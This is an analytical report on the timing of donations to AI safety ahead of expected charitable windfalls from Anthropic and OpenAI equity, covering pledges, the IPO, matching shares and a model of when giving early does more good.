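# Giving to AI safety before the money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares arrives

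## What money is expected, and who holds it?

This report covers a proposal to donate to AI safety before the windfall arrives, meaning the charitable money expected from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Outside the AI companies, philanthropy pays for much of this work, and most of that money comes from one funder. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, are now so valuable that their founders, their staff and the foundations tied to them hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These holders have promised a large part of that to charity, but very little of it has arrived so far.

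Some small donors have concluded that they should give before the money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares arrives. Small donors here are people who give from hundreds to a few hundred thousand dollars a year out of income or savings, too little to change a field's total funding. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a detection project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, started the discussion in December 2025. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he reasoned that if a lot of money is about to go to the charities a person cares about, that person's own dollars are worth more now. Most people who took up the question belong to effective altruism, a movement that urges its members to give where a dollar does the most measurable good and has many adherents at Anthropic.

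### How shares become money

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. A new employee receives a grant of either shares or options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted). The grant vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments over some years of work, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part. The type of equity matters to a would-be donor. Aspiriant, a wealth adviser, points out in its guide for Anthropic employees, *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), that types of equity that look alike on paper can differ greatly in how they are taxed and how soon they can be sold.

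Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no open market for them. A company can let staff sell a limited number of shares through an organised sale called a tender offer. Anthropic opened one in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares.

A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), puts a company's shares on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each the day before and raised a record $81.3 billion. A lock-up is a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, and often may not give away, most of their shares. For most of Anthropic's staff, it runs into spring 2027.

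Much of the giving will then pass through donor-advised funds (DAFs), which are charitable accounts. The donor pays in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants to working charities later. US law sets no deadline for those grants, so an employee can get the deduction for a large gift before any working charity receives the money. DAFs suit people whose shares have risen steeply, because giving the shares directly, rather than selling them first, usually avoids capital gains tax.

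### A fivefold rise in under a year

The dollar value of a promise to give a fraction of one's shares changes with the value of the company, and Anthropic's has risen so fast that figures used in the debate soon go out of date. A funding round announced in September 2025 valued the company at $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). The figure was about $300 billion when Kaufman wrote, and $380 billion in the February 2026 round. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than the $852 billion that OpenAI had given as its own value in March (Ruwitch, 2026). Anthropic submitted a draft of its listing documents to the regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's listing price in November implied a value of about $1.5 trillion.

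Existing holders' wealth grew more slowly than the company's valuation, because a company issues new shares when it raises money or pays its staff in equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion using the last private price, or about $59 a share. The rise from $59 to $83 a share is 41%, while the company's valuation rose by 55% over the same period because the number of shares also grew.

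In March, Transformer put the Anthropic founders' combined pledge at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. Anthropic's valuation has since nearly quadrupled, but the pledge is now worth only about three times that estimate because the founders own less than Forbes thought. According to share counts in the listing documents, the seven founders together own about 10% of the company, not the nearly 13% that 1.8% each would imply.

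### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Four pools of Anthropic shares are the only part of the windfall that outsiders can value with some confidence. Press reports have valued them using share prices from different days, so the reported dollar figures can't simply be added together. The table below values each pool at the listing price of $83 and at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 |
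| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge (80% of their holdings) | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $118 billion |
| Shares pledged by other staff | about 240 million | $20 billion | $21 billion |
| Company match on staff pledges | about 560 million | $46 billion | $49 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | $74 billion |

The founders' pledge is the largest. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah have each promised to give away 80% of their personal equity, an average of about $16 billion each at the listing price. The pledge is not legally binding, and they have not named recipients or dates. They may give through charities, private foundations, DAFs or other vehicles. Founders often hold on to their stock to keep control of their company, but these founders have less need to. A special share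 held through the founders' own company gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and, as Sataua explains, a founder keeps a say in how that share votes even after giving away as much as 98% of the stock they held at the listing.

The staff figures are less certain. On the day of the listing, the news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would owe about $53 billion in matching shares. Both estimates assumed a price of roughly $95, where the stock traded early on its first day, and the share counts in the table are those estimates divided by that price. Anthropic has some 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in the donation programme. If that is right, the average participant has pledged about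 $7.5 million at the listing price, before any match. Early employees must have pledged far more than that average, and recent ones far less.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the newest pool and the only one the company itself controls. Anthropic announced it in October 2026 and put in 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total at the end of June, counting options and similar claims. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would allow the next addition at about $124.50 a share.

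The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Anthropic chose this form so that it could move between different kinds of giving, but has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. It mentions two possible uses, large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic says AI safety research mostly stays inside the company, where it also has commercial value. The fund is therefore a doubtful source of money for independent safety groups, however large it grows.

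At $83 a share, the four pools are worth about $249 billion, or $137 billion without the founders. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. The stock has been volatile. It opened at $111.50 on its first day, closed that day at $97.17 and was below $88 two sessions later. The pools hold about three billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion.

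Anthropic also makes cash gifts, which are small compared with the pools. It has committed $200 million to research on AI and the labour market, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this counts as political spending rather than charity.

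### The equity match

Under its equity match, Anthropic adds its own shares to those an employee pledges to charity. The match is worth more than twice the staff's own pledges because its terms were much more generous in the company's early years. Staff who joined by the end of 2024 could pledge up to half of their grant, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. For those who joined later, it adds one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of the grant. Earlier staff kept the older terms. The founders get no match, so it will not add to their $112 billion.

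Take an engineer who joined in 2022 with a grant of 40,000 shares and pledged the maximum:

- The engineer pledges half the grant, 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at $83.
- Anthropic adds three for one, 60,000 shares, worth $4.98 million.
- Charity receives 80,000 shares, worth $6.64 million, and the engineer keeps 20,000.

A colleague who joined in 2025 with a grant of the same size can have at most 10,000 shares matched. Anthropic adds another 10,000, so charity receives 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million. A full pledge therefore sends charity twice the employee's grant under the old terms, but only half of it under the new ones. Early employees also tended to get more shares, because each share was worth far less when they joined, so most of the staff money probably belongs to a fairly small number of people who arrived before 2025.

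TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching are consistent with this. The ratio of match to pledges is 2.3 to 1. If every pledged share is matched at one of the two rates, about 65% of the pledged stock must be matched three for one. The proportion would be higher if some employees have pledged more than the company will match.

The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US regulator, gives them the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares. A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity can expect the full market price. Each matching share slightly reduces the portion of the company that Anthropic's other shareholders own. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*,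 highlighted the non-cash expense that the matching shares produced in the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

Two charities already hold Anthropic shares. Along with the matching plan, Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies with its prospectus, under which Dario Amodei votes those charities' shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

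### OpenAI and the early investors

In OpenAI's case, most of the money that can be identified already belongs to a nonprofit. OpenAI began as a charity and later ran its business through a subsidiary. In October 2025 it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares after the reorganisation.

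Estimates of the foundation's stake vary with the date. *$1 billion is not enough*, a 2026 forum post that criticises the foundation for slowness, puts it at 27% and well over $150 billion. At the March valuation of $852 billion, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, less any dilution from OpenAI's sales of new shares. No individual has to decide to donate this money, but the foundation has promised only $25 billion of it, with no date for the whole sum, and at least $1 billion over the year after its announcement. Counting the entire stake as part of the windfall would overstate what charities can expect for a long time.

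OpenAI's current and former staff also own a great deal of stock. TechCrunch's estimate covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable public total of what OpenAI's employees have promised to charity, so any number for this pool is a guess. Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated intended philanthropy across the leading US AI firms at no less than $37 billion a year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, calls this napkin math, which seems fair, and some of the intended gifts may not be made.

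Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested in Anthropic when it was small. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally; they have not disclosed which nonprofit. Unlike the employees, these investors were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. They don't need to be persuaded of the cause, and their gains let them spend more on it.

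### What AI safety nonprofits receive now

One estimate puts philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 at $1.6 billion. Of that, $1.2 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna and called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. All other donors account for the remaining $400 million.

The estimate that Coefficient Giving will spend $1.2 billion on AI safety in 2026 may be too high. According to AsiaOne, it has given more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare. A commenter on *$1 billion is not enough* thought that 2025 was the first year in which its total giving reached $1 billion. If so, it would probably have to give more to AI safety in 2026 than it gave to all its causes in 2025. That is possible for a funder that has been raising its commitments quickly, but if the true figure is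 lower, the windfall is larger by comparison.

AI safety philanthropy depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving itself wrote that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to come in and correct its blind spots. Transformer, which reported this, also has Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

The $1.6 billion is a yearly flow, while the $249 billion is a stock that its owners may spend over decades, so comparing them fairly requires assuming a rate of spending. American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, and although DAFs and individuals face no such rule, 5% is a reasonable marker for slow giving. At $83 a share, the staff pledges and the match together are worth about $66 billion, and 5% of that is $3.3 billion a year. Nearly half of that yearly sum would have to go to AI safety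 to double the field's present funding. Including the founders' pledge raises the yearly sum to about $8.9 billion, of which 18% would be enough. If the same donors instead spent everything evenly over ten years, 9% would be enough.

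## Why would a gift made before the windfall do more good than the same gift made after it?

The case for giving early rests on diminishing returns. A charity tends to pay for its most useful work first, so an extra dollar does less good once the charity has plenty of money. If the windfall is about to multiply the funding for some kind of work, a dollar given to that work now should do more good than a dollar given afterwards. The size of the advantage depends on how much funding grows, how steeply returns diminish, how likely the windfall is, and what the donor could earn by investing the money in the meantime.

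### Kaufman's example

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) was deciding how much to donate that December. He usually gave half his income but was thinking of adding some of his savings. Anthropic was reportedly considering a listing, and a prediction market put the median date at June 2027, about seven months after the actual listing. Kaufman thought gifts from its employees could total billions.

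In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He could give it all now, or $100,000 in each year. Both plans include $100,000 now, so they differ only in when the second $100,000 arrives. If it arrives now, it raises the charity's income this year by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. If it arrives next year, it raises that year's income by 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million.

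When a reader asked how steeply the returns to charities diminish, Kaufman replied that his argument was less about diminishing returns than about steadier funding, which he said is usually much more valuable to projects. The two ideas overlap, because if returns diminish within each year, moving money from a rich year to a poor one does more good. But a charity also can't hire and train people fast enough to use ten times its budget well in a single year. Kaufman had seen how long growth takes while running his own detection project, and he thought gifts that prepare organisations for later money were especially valuable.

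He also said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if its staff had little chance to sell shares for a long time, or if they turned out to want to fund different things. He still thought money would probably do a lot more good if given in the next few months than in a few years.

Kaufman then acted on the argument. He and his wife had given half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they gave 81%, or $142,488, drawing $72,000 from savings (Kaufman 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*). They planned to keep drawing down their savings, and Kaufman concluded that they should also stop paying into their retirement accounts. The windfall was only part of his reason. He also thought they were living through a critical window for preventing very powerful AI from being disastrous, which would favour early giving even if no new donors were coming.

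### The arrival of a large funder at 80,000 Hours

Kaufman's precedent was 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. He wished he had given it more before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding it. The charity raised about $1 million in the year to February 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended a grant of $1,125,000 for new junior staff, pay rises of about 30% and marketing, with a substantial part held back for the second year.

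That roughly doubled the money available to the charity, a much smaller increase than the tenfold rise in Kaufman's example. The terms of the next grant also complicate his regret, because Open Philanthropy in effect matched every dollar that other people gave in 2017. It planned to give 80,000 Hours the smallest of three sums in 2018: $1.25 million, the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or the amount that would bring the charity's bank balance to $3.75 million. The amount from other donors was the smallest, so Open Philanthropy recommended $510,000.

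A person who gave $1,000 in 2017 therefore brought the charity $2,000. If doubling a charity's budget halves the value of the next dollar, a one-for-one match fully offsets that loss for the charity. The overall benefit of the match was smaller, because Open Philanthropy would presumably have spent the matching money on something else. Still, small donors who gave after the large funder arrived did better than the 9%-against-1% comparison implies.

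The case also supports Kaufman because earlier gifts to 80,000 Hours may have helped to bring in the large grant, an effect his example doesn't capture. Those gifts paid for work that changed people's career plans, and Open Philanthropy justified the grant partly by that record. By its own weighted count, 80,000 Hours had caused about 1,500 significant changes by November 2016, some 900 of them that year.

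### Deriving the early-giving ratio

The early-giving ratio is the value of a dollar given now divided by the value of the same dollar held and given after the windfall. If the ratio is above 1, giving now does more good.

Let F be the total that all donors give to some kind of work in a year. Assume that marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, is proportional to F^(−η), where η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. At η = 0, every dollar does the same amount of good. Doubling the funding halves the marginal value at η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at η = 2.

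A dollar given now does good proportional to (F now)^(−η). A donor who waits instead has 1 + r dollars to give, where r is the return over the whole waiting period, after any tax and fees. Each of those dollars does good proportional to (F later)^(−η). Dividing the first value by the second gives:

early-giving ratio = (F later / F now)^η / (1 + r)

The break-even return is the value of r that makes the ratio 1, so that giving now and waiting do equal good. It equals the ratio before returns, minus 1. If a dollar given now does twice as much good as a dollar given later, the donor's money has to double, a return of 100%, for waiting to do as much good as giving now.

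With η = 1, the total value of a year's funding rises with its natural logarithm. In Kaufman's example, giving the second $100,000 now adds ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.0870. Giving it next year adds ln(10.1/10), or 0.00995. The first figure is about 8.7 times the second, so the break-even return is about 770%. The ratio is a little below 10 because Kaufman's own gifts raise the charity's funding this year.

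The same calculation gives the value added by the whole $200,000. The units have no meaning on their own, but the plans can be compared:

| Plan for the $200,000 | Charity's income this year | Charity's income next year | Value added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All now | $1.2 million | $10 million | 0.182 |
| Half in each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | 0.105 |
| All next year | $1 million | $10.2 million | 0.020 |

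Giving everything now does about 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money and nine times as much as giving it all later. A donor would need $9 million to bring this year's income up to next year's, at which point timing would stop mattering. Small donors give far less than that, so under the formula they do the most good by giving either everything now or everything later, depending on whether the ratio is above or below 1.

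A large funder has a harder problem, because its own spending changes F. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculated how fast a single funder should spend if it controlled all the money meant for AI safety. It concluded that the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. This also favours earlier spending, but for the field as a whole, whereas Kaufman asked what one person should do when other people's plans are already fixed.

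### Why η = 1 is the usual starting point

Returns to research need not be logarithmic, but there is a reasonable theoretical case for expecting them to be. In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt considered a field with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, where the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Suppose there are about as many problems that cost $10,000 to $100,000 to solve as problems that cost $100,000 to $1 million. Solving the second group costs ten times as much as solving the first and produces about the same benefit. If this pattern holds across the range of costs, returns are logarithmic, and each doubling of spending adds about as much progress as the previous doubling.

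The result can hold even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which they work on every problem at once. In one version with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal value by a factor of only about 1.4, or an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, or an η of about 0.9. The factor is lower with 100 problems because the field is running out of them. He doubted that this happens often, since work in most fields raises new questions, but he warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

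The ratio depends heavily on η. If funding is certain to rise tenfold, the ratio before returns is 3.2 at η = 0.5, 10 at η = 1 and 32 at η = 1.5. The value of 1 is a default, and estimates from actual grantmaking could differ from it substantially.

A single charity can differ from the field as a whole. A new organisation may need a minimum sum before it can hire anyone, so that its first $50,000 achieves almost nothing and its next $50,000 achieves a lot. The formula doesn't apply over that range, because returns are increasing. If other donors won't supply the rest of the money this year, a small early gift to such a group may do less than a later one.

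### Allowing for the chance that funding stays flat

Kaufman's example treats next year's $10 million as certain. Suppose instead that funding rises tenfold with probability p and otherwise stays where it is, with η = 1. A held dollar loses nine-tenths of its value if the windfall comes and none of it if the windfall fails. Before returns, its expected value compared with a dollar given now is:

0.1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p

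The early-giving ratio before returns is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is about 1.8 at p = 0.5 and 10 if the rise is certain.

A larger windfall doesn't raise the ratio much. Even if the new money made a held dollar worthless, that dollar would keep its full value if the windfall failed to arrive, which has probability 1 − p. The ratio before returns therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The table gives the ratio for several cases, with the break-even return in brackets.

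| Chance that funding rises | Funding doubles | Funding rises tenfold | Limit for a windfall of any size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.1 (11%) | 1.2 (22%) | 1.25 (25%) |
| 50% | 1.3 (33%) | 1.8 (82%) | 2 (100%) |
| 80% | 1.7 (67%) | 3.6 (257%) | 5 (400%) |
| 100% | 2 (100%) | 10 (900%) | no limit |

These are total returns over the whole wait. If the wait is two years, the break-even return for a tenfold rise is about 10% a year at p = 0.2, 35% at p = 0.5 and 89% at p = 0.8.

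The doubling column is closer to what one might expect for AI safety as a whole. If Anthropic's founders and staff spent their pledges and the match evenly over ten years, AI safety funding would need 81% of that money to rise tenfold and 9% to double. Some charities' income could still rise tenfold, as in Kaufman's example, while others get nothing.

If funding has a 50% chance of rising tenfold, a dollar given now does 1.8 times as much good as a dollar held until later. To get this ratio, the donor averages the value of a held dollar across the possible outcomes, and most of that value comes from the outcome in which little new money arrives. Using expected funding instead, which is 5.5 times the present level, would overstate the ratio as 5.5.

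For the same reason, once the windfall is large, its probability matters more than its size. At p = 0.5, increasing the rise from tenfold to a hundredfold moves the ratio only from 1.8 to 2.0. With a tenfold rise, increasing p from 0.5 to 0.8 doubles the ratio. Day-to-day swings in Anthropic's share price therefore matter less to a small donor than whether the shareholders will fund the work the donor cares about.

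Each of Kaufman's doubts lowers p. Suppose a donor in December 2025 had put the chance that Anthropic kept its value at 90%, the chance that staff could sell soon enough at 80%, and the chance that they would fund the donor's preferred work at 60%. Multiplying these chances gives a p of 43%, and the ratio for a tenfold rise is 1.6. If the donor became certain about the first two, the ratio would rise only to 2.2. Anthropic's listing has removed some of the doubt about whether staff will be able to sell, but it hasn't settled what they will fund.

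Assuming that funding otherwise stays flat may also overstate the case for early giving. A crash in AI shares could shrink the windfall and also hurt existing funders, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic. If funding halved whenever the windfall failed, a held dollar would do twice as much good in that case. With p at 0.5 and a tenfold rise otherwise, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 0.95, and waiting would be slightly better even if the held money earned no return. At p = 0.8, the ratio would still be about 2.1.

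This argument doesn't show that giving today does more good than giving the day before the new money arrives. By the formula alone, a donor who knew the date could earn a return until then and still give while funds were short. But nobody knows the date, and even the prediction market was off by seven months. A charity also needs time to spend a gift, and if it holds the money until after the windfall, the donor gains nothing by giving early.

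### The return on money held

Ordinary investment returns seldom make waiting the better choice. At 7% a year for two years, r is 14.5%. With a 50% chance that funding doubles, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.16, so giving now is still better. With only a 20% chance of a doubling, the ratio is 0.97, so waiting is slightly better.

Some people expect far higher returns from AI investments. Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for waiting on that basis. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that donors who take advanced AI seriously could plausibly expect their money to grow 10 to 100 times. If a donor's money grew tenfold, then at η = 1 an early gift would do more good only if funding grew more than tenfold.

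Carol N replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. The post points out that most of the future donors already hold AI shares, so a boom would enlarge their gifts too. It assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding, which for a small gift is equivalent to setting η = 1. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion now and supply half of all funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then other donors' giving has also grown tenfold, from a potential $100 billion a year to $1 trillion, so the donor's share is about 1%.

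In Kaufman's example, suppose that $9 million of next year's $10 million comes from AI shares and that the small donor holds the same shares. If the shares rise tenfold, other donors give $91 million and each dollar the small donor held becomes $10. At η = 1, a dollar given now then does 9.1 times as much good as a dollar held until next year, compared with 10 times if the shares hadn't moved. But this result depends heavily on η. At η = 0.5, the same rise reduces the ratio from 3.2 to just under 1, so waiting becomes slightly better. Much of the disagreement about AI returns is therefore about how steeply returns to giving diminish.

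Since Anthropic listed, small donors can buy the same shares that the windfall donors hold. Holding them while waiting to give is less attractive than their expected return suggests, because the shares do best when extra donations are needed least. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shares double and funding rises tenfold, and a 20% chance that they lose four-fifths of their value and funding stays flat. The shares' expected return is 64%, but a dollar held in them has an expected charitable value of only 20 cents, compared with 28 cents for a dollar held in cash. The early-giving ratio is therefore 5 for a donor holding the shares and 3.6 for one holding cash.

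People who disagree about whether to give now or later could trade. *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* describes a swap in which one donor gives cash now and an Anthropic employee hands over shares for later giving. In its example, the shares rise fivefold by 2028 and the cash donor can then direct $500,000 to charity. If the two sides swap equal amounts, an employee who expects that rise and still agrees must think a dollar now is worth at least five in 2028. The proposal suggests several reasons for agreeing, including that good opportunities may disappear and that the employee may want to hedge against Anthropic doing badly.

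MacAskill's argument is mainly about large donors. In a draft that Manifund saw, he estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund favoured 30% to 50%. In its summary, Forethought describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a small donor can put everything into the best opportunities available now, while a billionaire who spent everything now would soon have to fund weaker ones.

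### What the ratio takes for granted

The formula holds only if several assumptions about the work the donor supports are true. Each depends on the answer to a separate question about the windfall or the charities.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong | Question that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new donors will fund the same work as the small donor | Funding for that work stays flat, and the ratio falls to 1/(1 + r) | How much would reach AI safety, and which kinds of work? |
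| Lack of money is what holds the work back | An early gift may sit unspent | What can money given now build before the windfall? |
| A given budget does the same good in either year | The ratio is too high or too low | What can money given now build before the windfall? |
| The donor has the right value for p | The ratio can change several-fold | When can the shares be turned into grants? Could the money fail to arrive? |
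| η is about 1, and large funders haven't already adjusted their spending | The fall in marginal value may be much smaller | How far would the new money crowd out later small gifts? |

Staff shortages can make the ratio too high or too low. If a charity already has more money than it can use, an early gift adds little, and the ratio is too high. If it can use more money now but will run short of capable staff when the windfall comes, later gifts will do even less than the formula predicts, and the ratio is too low. Kaufman expected the second situation for the work he most wanted to support.

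If the same budget would do *a* times as much good after the windfall as it does now, the ratio of an early gift's value to a later one's is divided by *a*. With a 50% chance of a tenfold rise in funding, waiting does more good, ignoring investment returns, only if *a* is above 1.8. Donors may learn enough in a year or two to choose better projects, which would raise *a*. MacAskill argues that AI able to replace human workers would remove the difficulty of hiring, which would raise *a* further. Manifund replies that donors learn largely by making grants and seeing what works, so if everyone waits, they will know less when the large sums arrive. Some opportunities also expire, so a donor who holds money until after an election can't spend it on that election, however much the investment has earned.

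## What can money given now build before the windfall?

An early gift can also make later money more valuable, because organisations need time before they can use large sums. If a gift lets a group start hiring and training people sooner, the group can use more of the windfall later. Kaufman gave this as one reason for drawing on his savings.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reasons the same way. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need "calendar time" to expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. The funder expects a wave of new donors, though it doesn't know how large or how soon, and wants groups to be ready for them.

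### A group that can at most triple its budget

Suppose a group has $1 million to spend this year and can at most triple its spending from one year to the next. Next year, windfall donors will give it as much as it can use, which will be $3 million. If a small donor adds $200,000 now, the group will spend $1.2 million this year and can use $3.6 million next year, $600,000 more than it could have otherwise. If the donor waits until next year, windfall donors will already be giving the group all it can use, and the $200,000 will have to go elsewhere.

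Even if the group's spending has no diminishing returns (η = 0 in the earlier formula), giving early still does more good, because the group has no way to use a dollar given later.

The donor can't take credit for the whole $600,000, though. Windfall donors supply it, and they would otherwise have spent it on something else. Let v be the good a dollar does in its next-best use, as a fraction of the good it does in this group. The early gift is then worth 200,000 + 600,000 × (1 − v), and a held gift is worth 200,000 × v. Dividing the first by the second gives, before investment returns:

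early-giving ratio = (4 − 3v) / v

If the early gift pays for work but doesn't help the group to grow, the ratio is only 1/v.

| Value of the next-best use (v) | Ratio if the gift doesn't help growth | Ratio if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

Extra capacity to use funding in this group has no value if the windfall donors have other uses for their money that are just as good. The case for building this capacity now is strongest for work that few organisations can do well.

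The gain also doesn't compound forever. A group that triples every year grows by 20% in about two months, so the $200,000 in effect puts it about two months ahead. That lead ends when the group reaches the size it wants to be.

### When the effect disappears

A group that can expand without the gift gains no extra capacity from it. If it has $200,000 in reserves and trusts that the windfall will come, it can spend the reserves now and refill them next year. It could also borrow, or hire on the expectation of future donations. In each case it reaches $1.2 million anyway, and the gift leaves it with more in the bank. New groups seldom have reserves, and few lenders will lend against donations that nobody has promised, so the argument for giving now applies best to new groups. It hardly applies to Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab for which Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended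 more than $70 million over two years.

The effect also disappears if the new money arrives slowly. A group that can triple in a year can easily absorb an extra 50%. The forum post *What if the third wave is a puddle* argues that a modest windfall would be a trickle and wouldn't shock the charities that receive it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* is less pessimistic. It estimates the philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion and describes spending of about 10% a year as plausible, but calls the pace in the early years highly uncertain.

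### How fast AI safety groups have grown

Funding for AI safety has recently grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. That makes the $1.2 billion estimate for the year look more plausible, although a single commitment can cover several years of spending. By one count, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, a rise of about 40% a year. That growth rate is rough because the count leaves out many university researchers.

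Individual groups have grown faster than the field, but few seem to have tripled in a year once they were established. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden scheming, launched with eight people in May 2023. It now has around forty, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), so it has grown by roughly 65% a year. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, may grow faster. Coefficient Giving says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, helped by a $68 million grant over three years.

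If the group in the example grew at Apollo's pace, the $200,000 would let it use only $330,000 more next year, instead of $600,000. But it would put the group more than four months ahead, because a slower-growing group takes longer to grow by the same 20%.

New groups can grow much faster from a tiny base. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, began as a planned six-month project. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes how it grew. Donors using Manifund's platform gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants worth $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new research organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million.

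Manifund compares this to an early investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. That figure compares two amounts of money raised and doesn't directly measure how much good either did. The 20% is a guess, and Manifund picked the case because it went so well. Timaeus's founder claims only that the first grant let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have, which is easier to believe.

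### What holds them back

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Even with money available, each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, and a group that grows too quickly overwhelms its existing staff. Many groups therefore hire only people who need little supervision. These are impressions rather than measurements, but MATS trains newcomers, so it has little reason to invent a shortage of senior staff.

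MATS's admissions fit this account. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a typical cohort as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At that size, roughly one applicant in eighteen could get a place. Some of the rest were surely unsuitable, so the ratio doesn't prove that the field is losing 2,000 good researchers. But MATS has nearly one mentor for every fellow, so to double its intake it would need more mentors as well as more office space.

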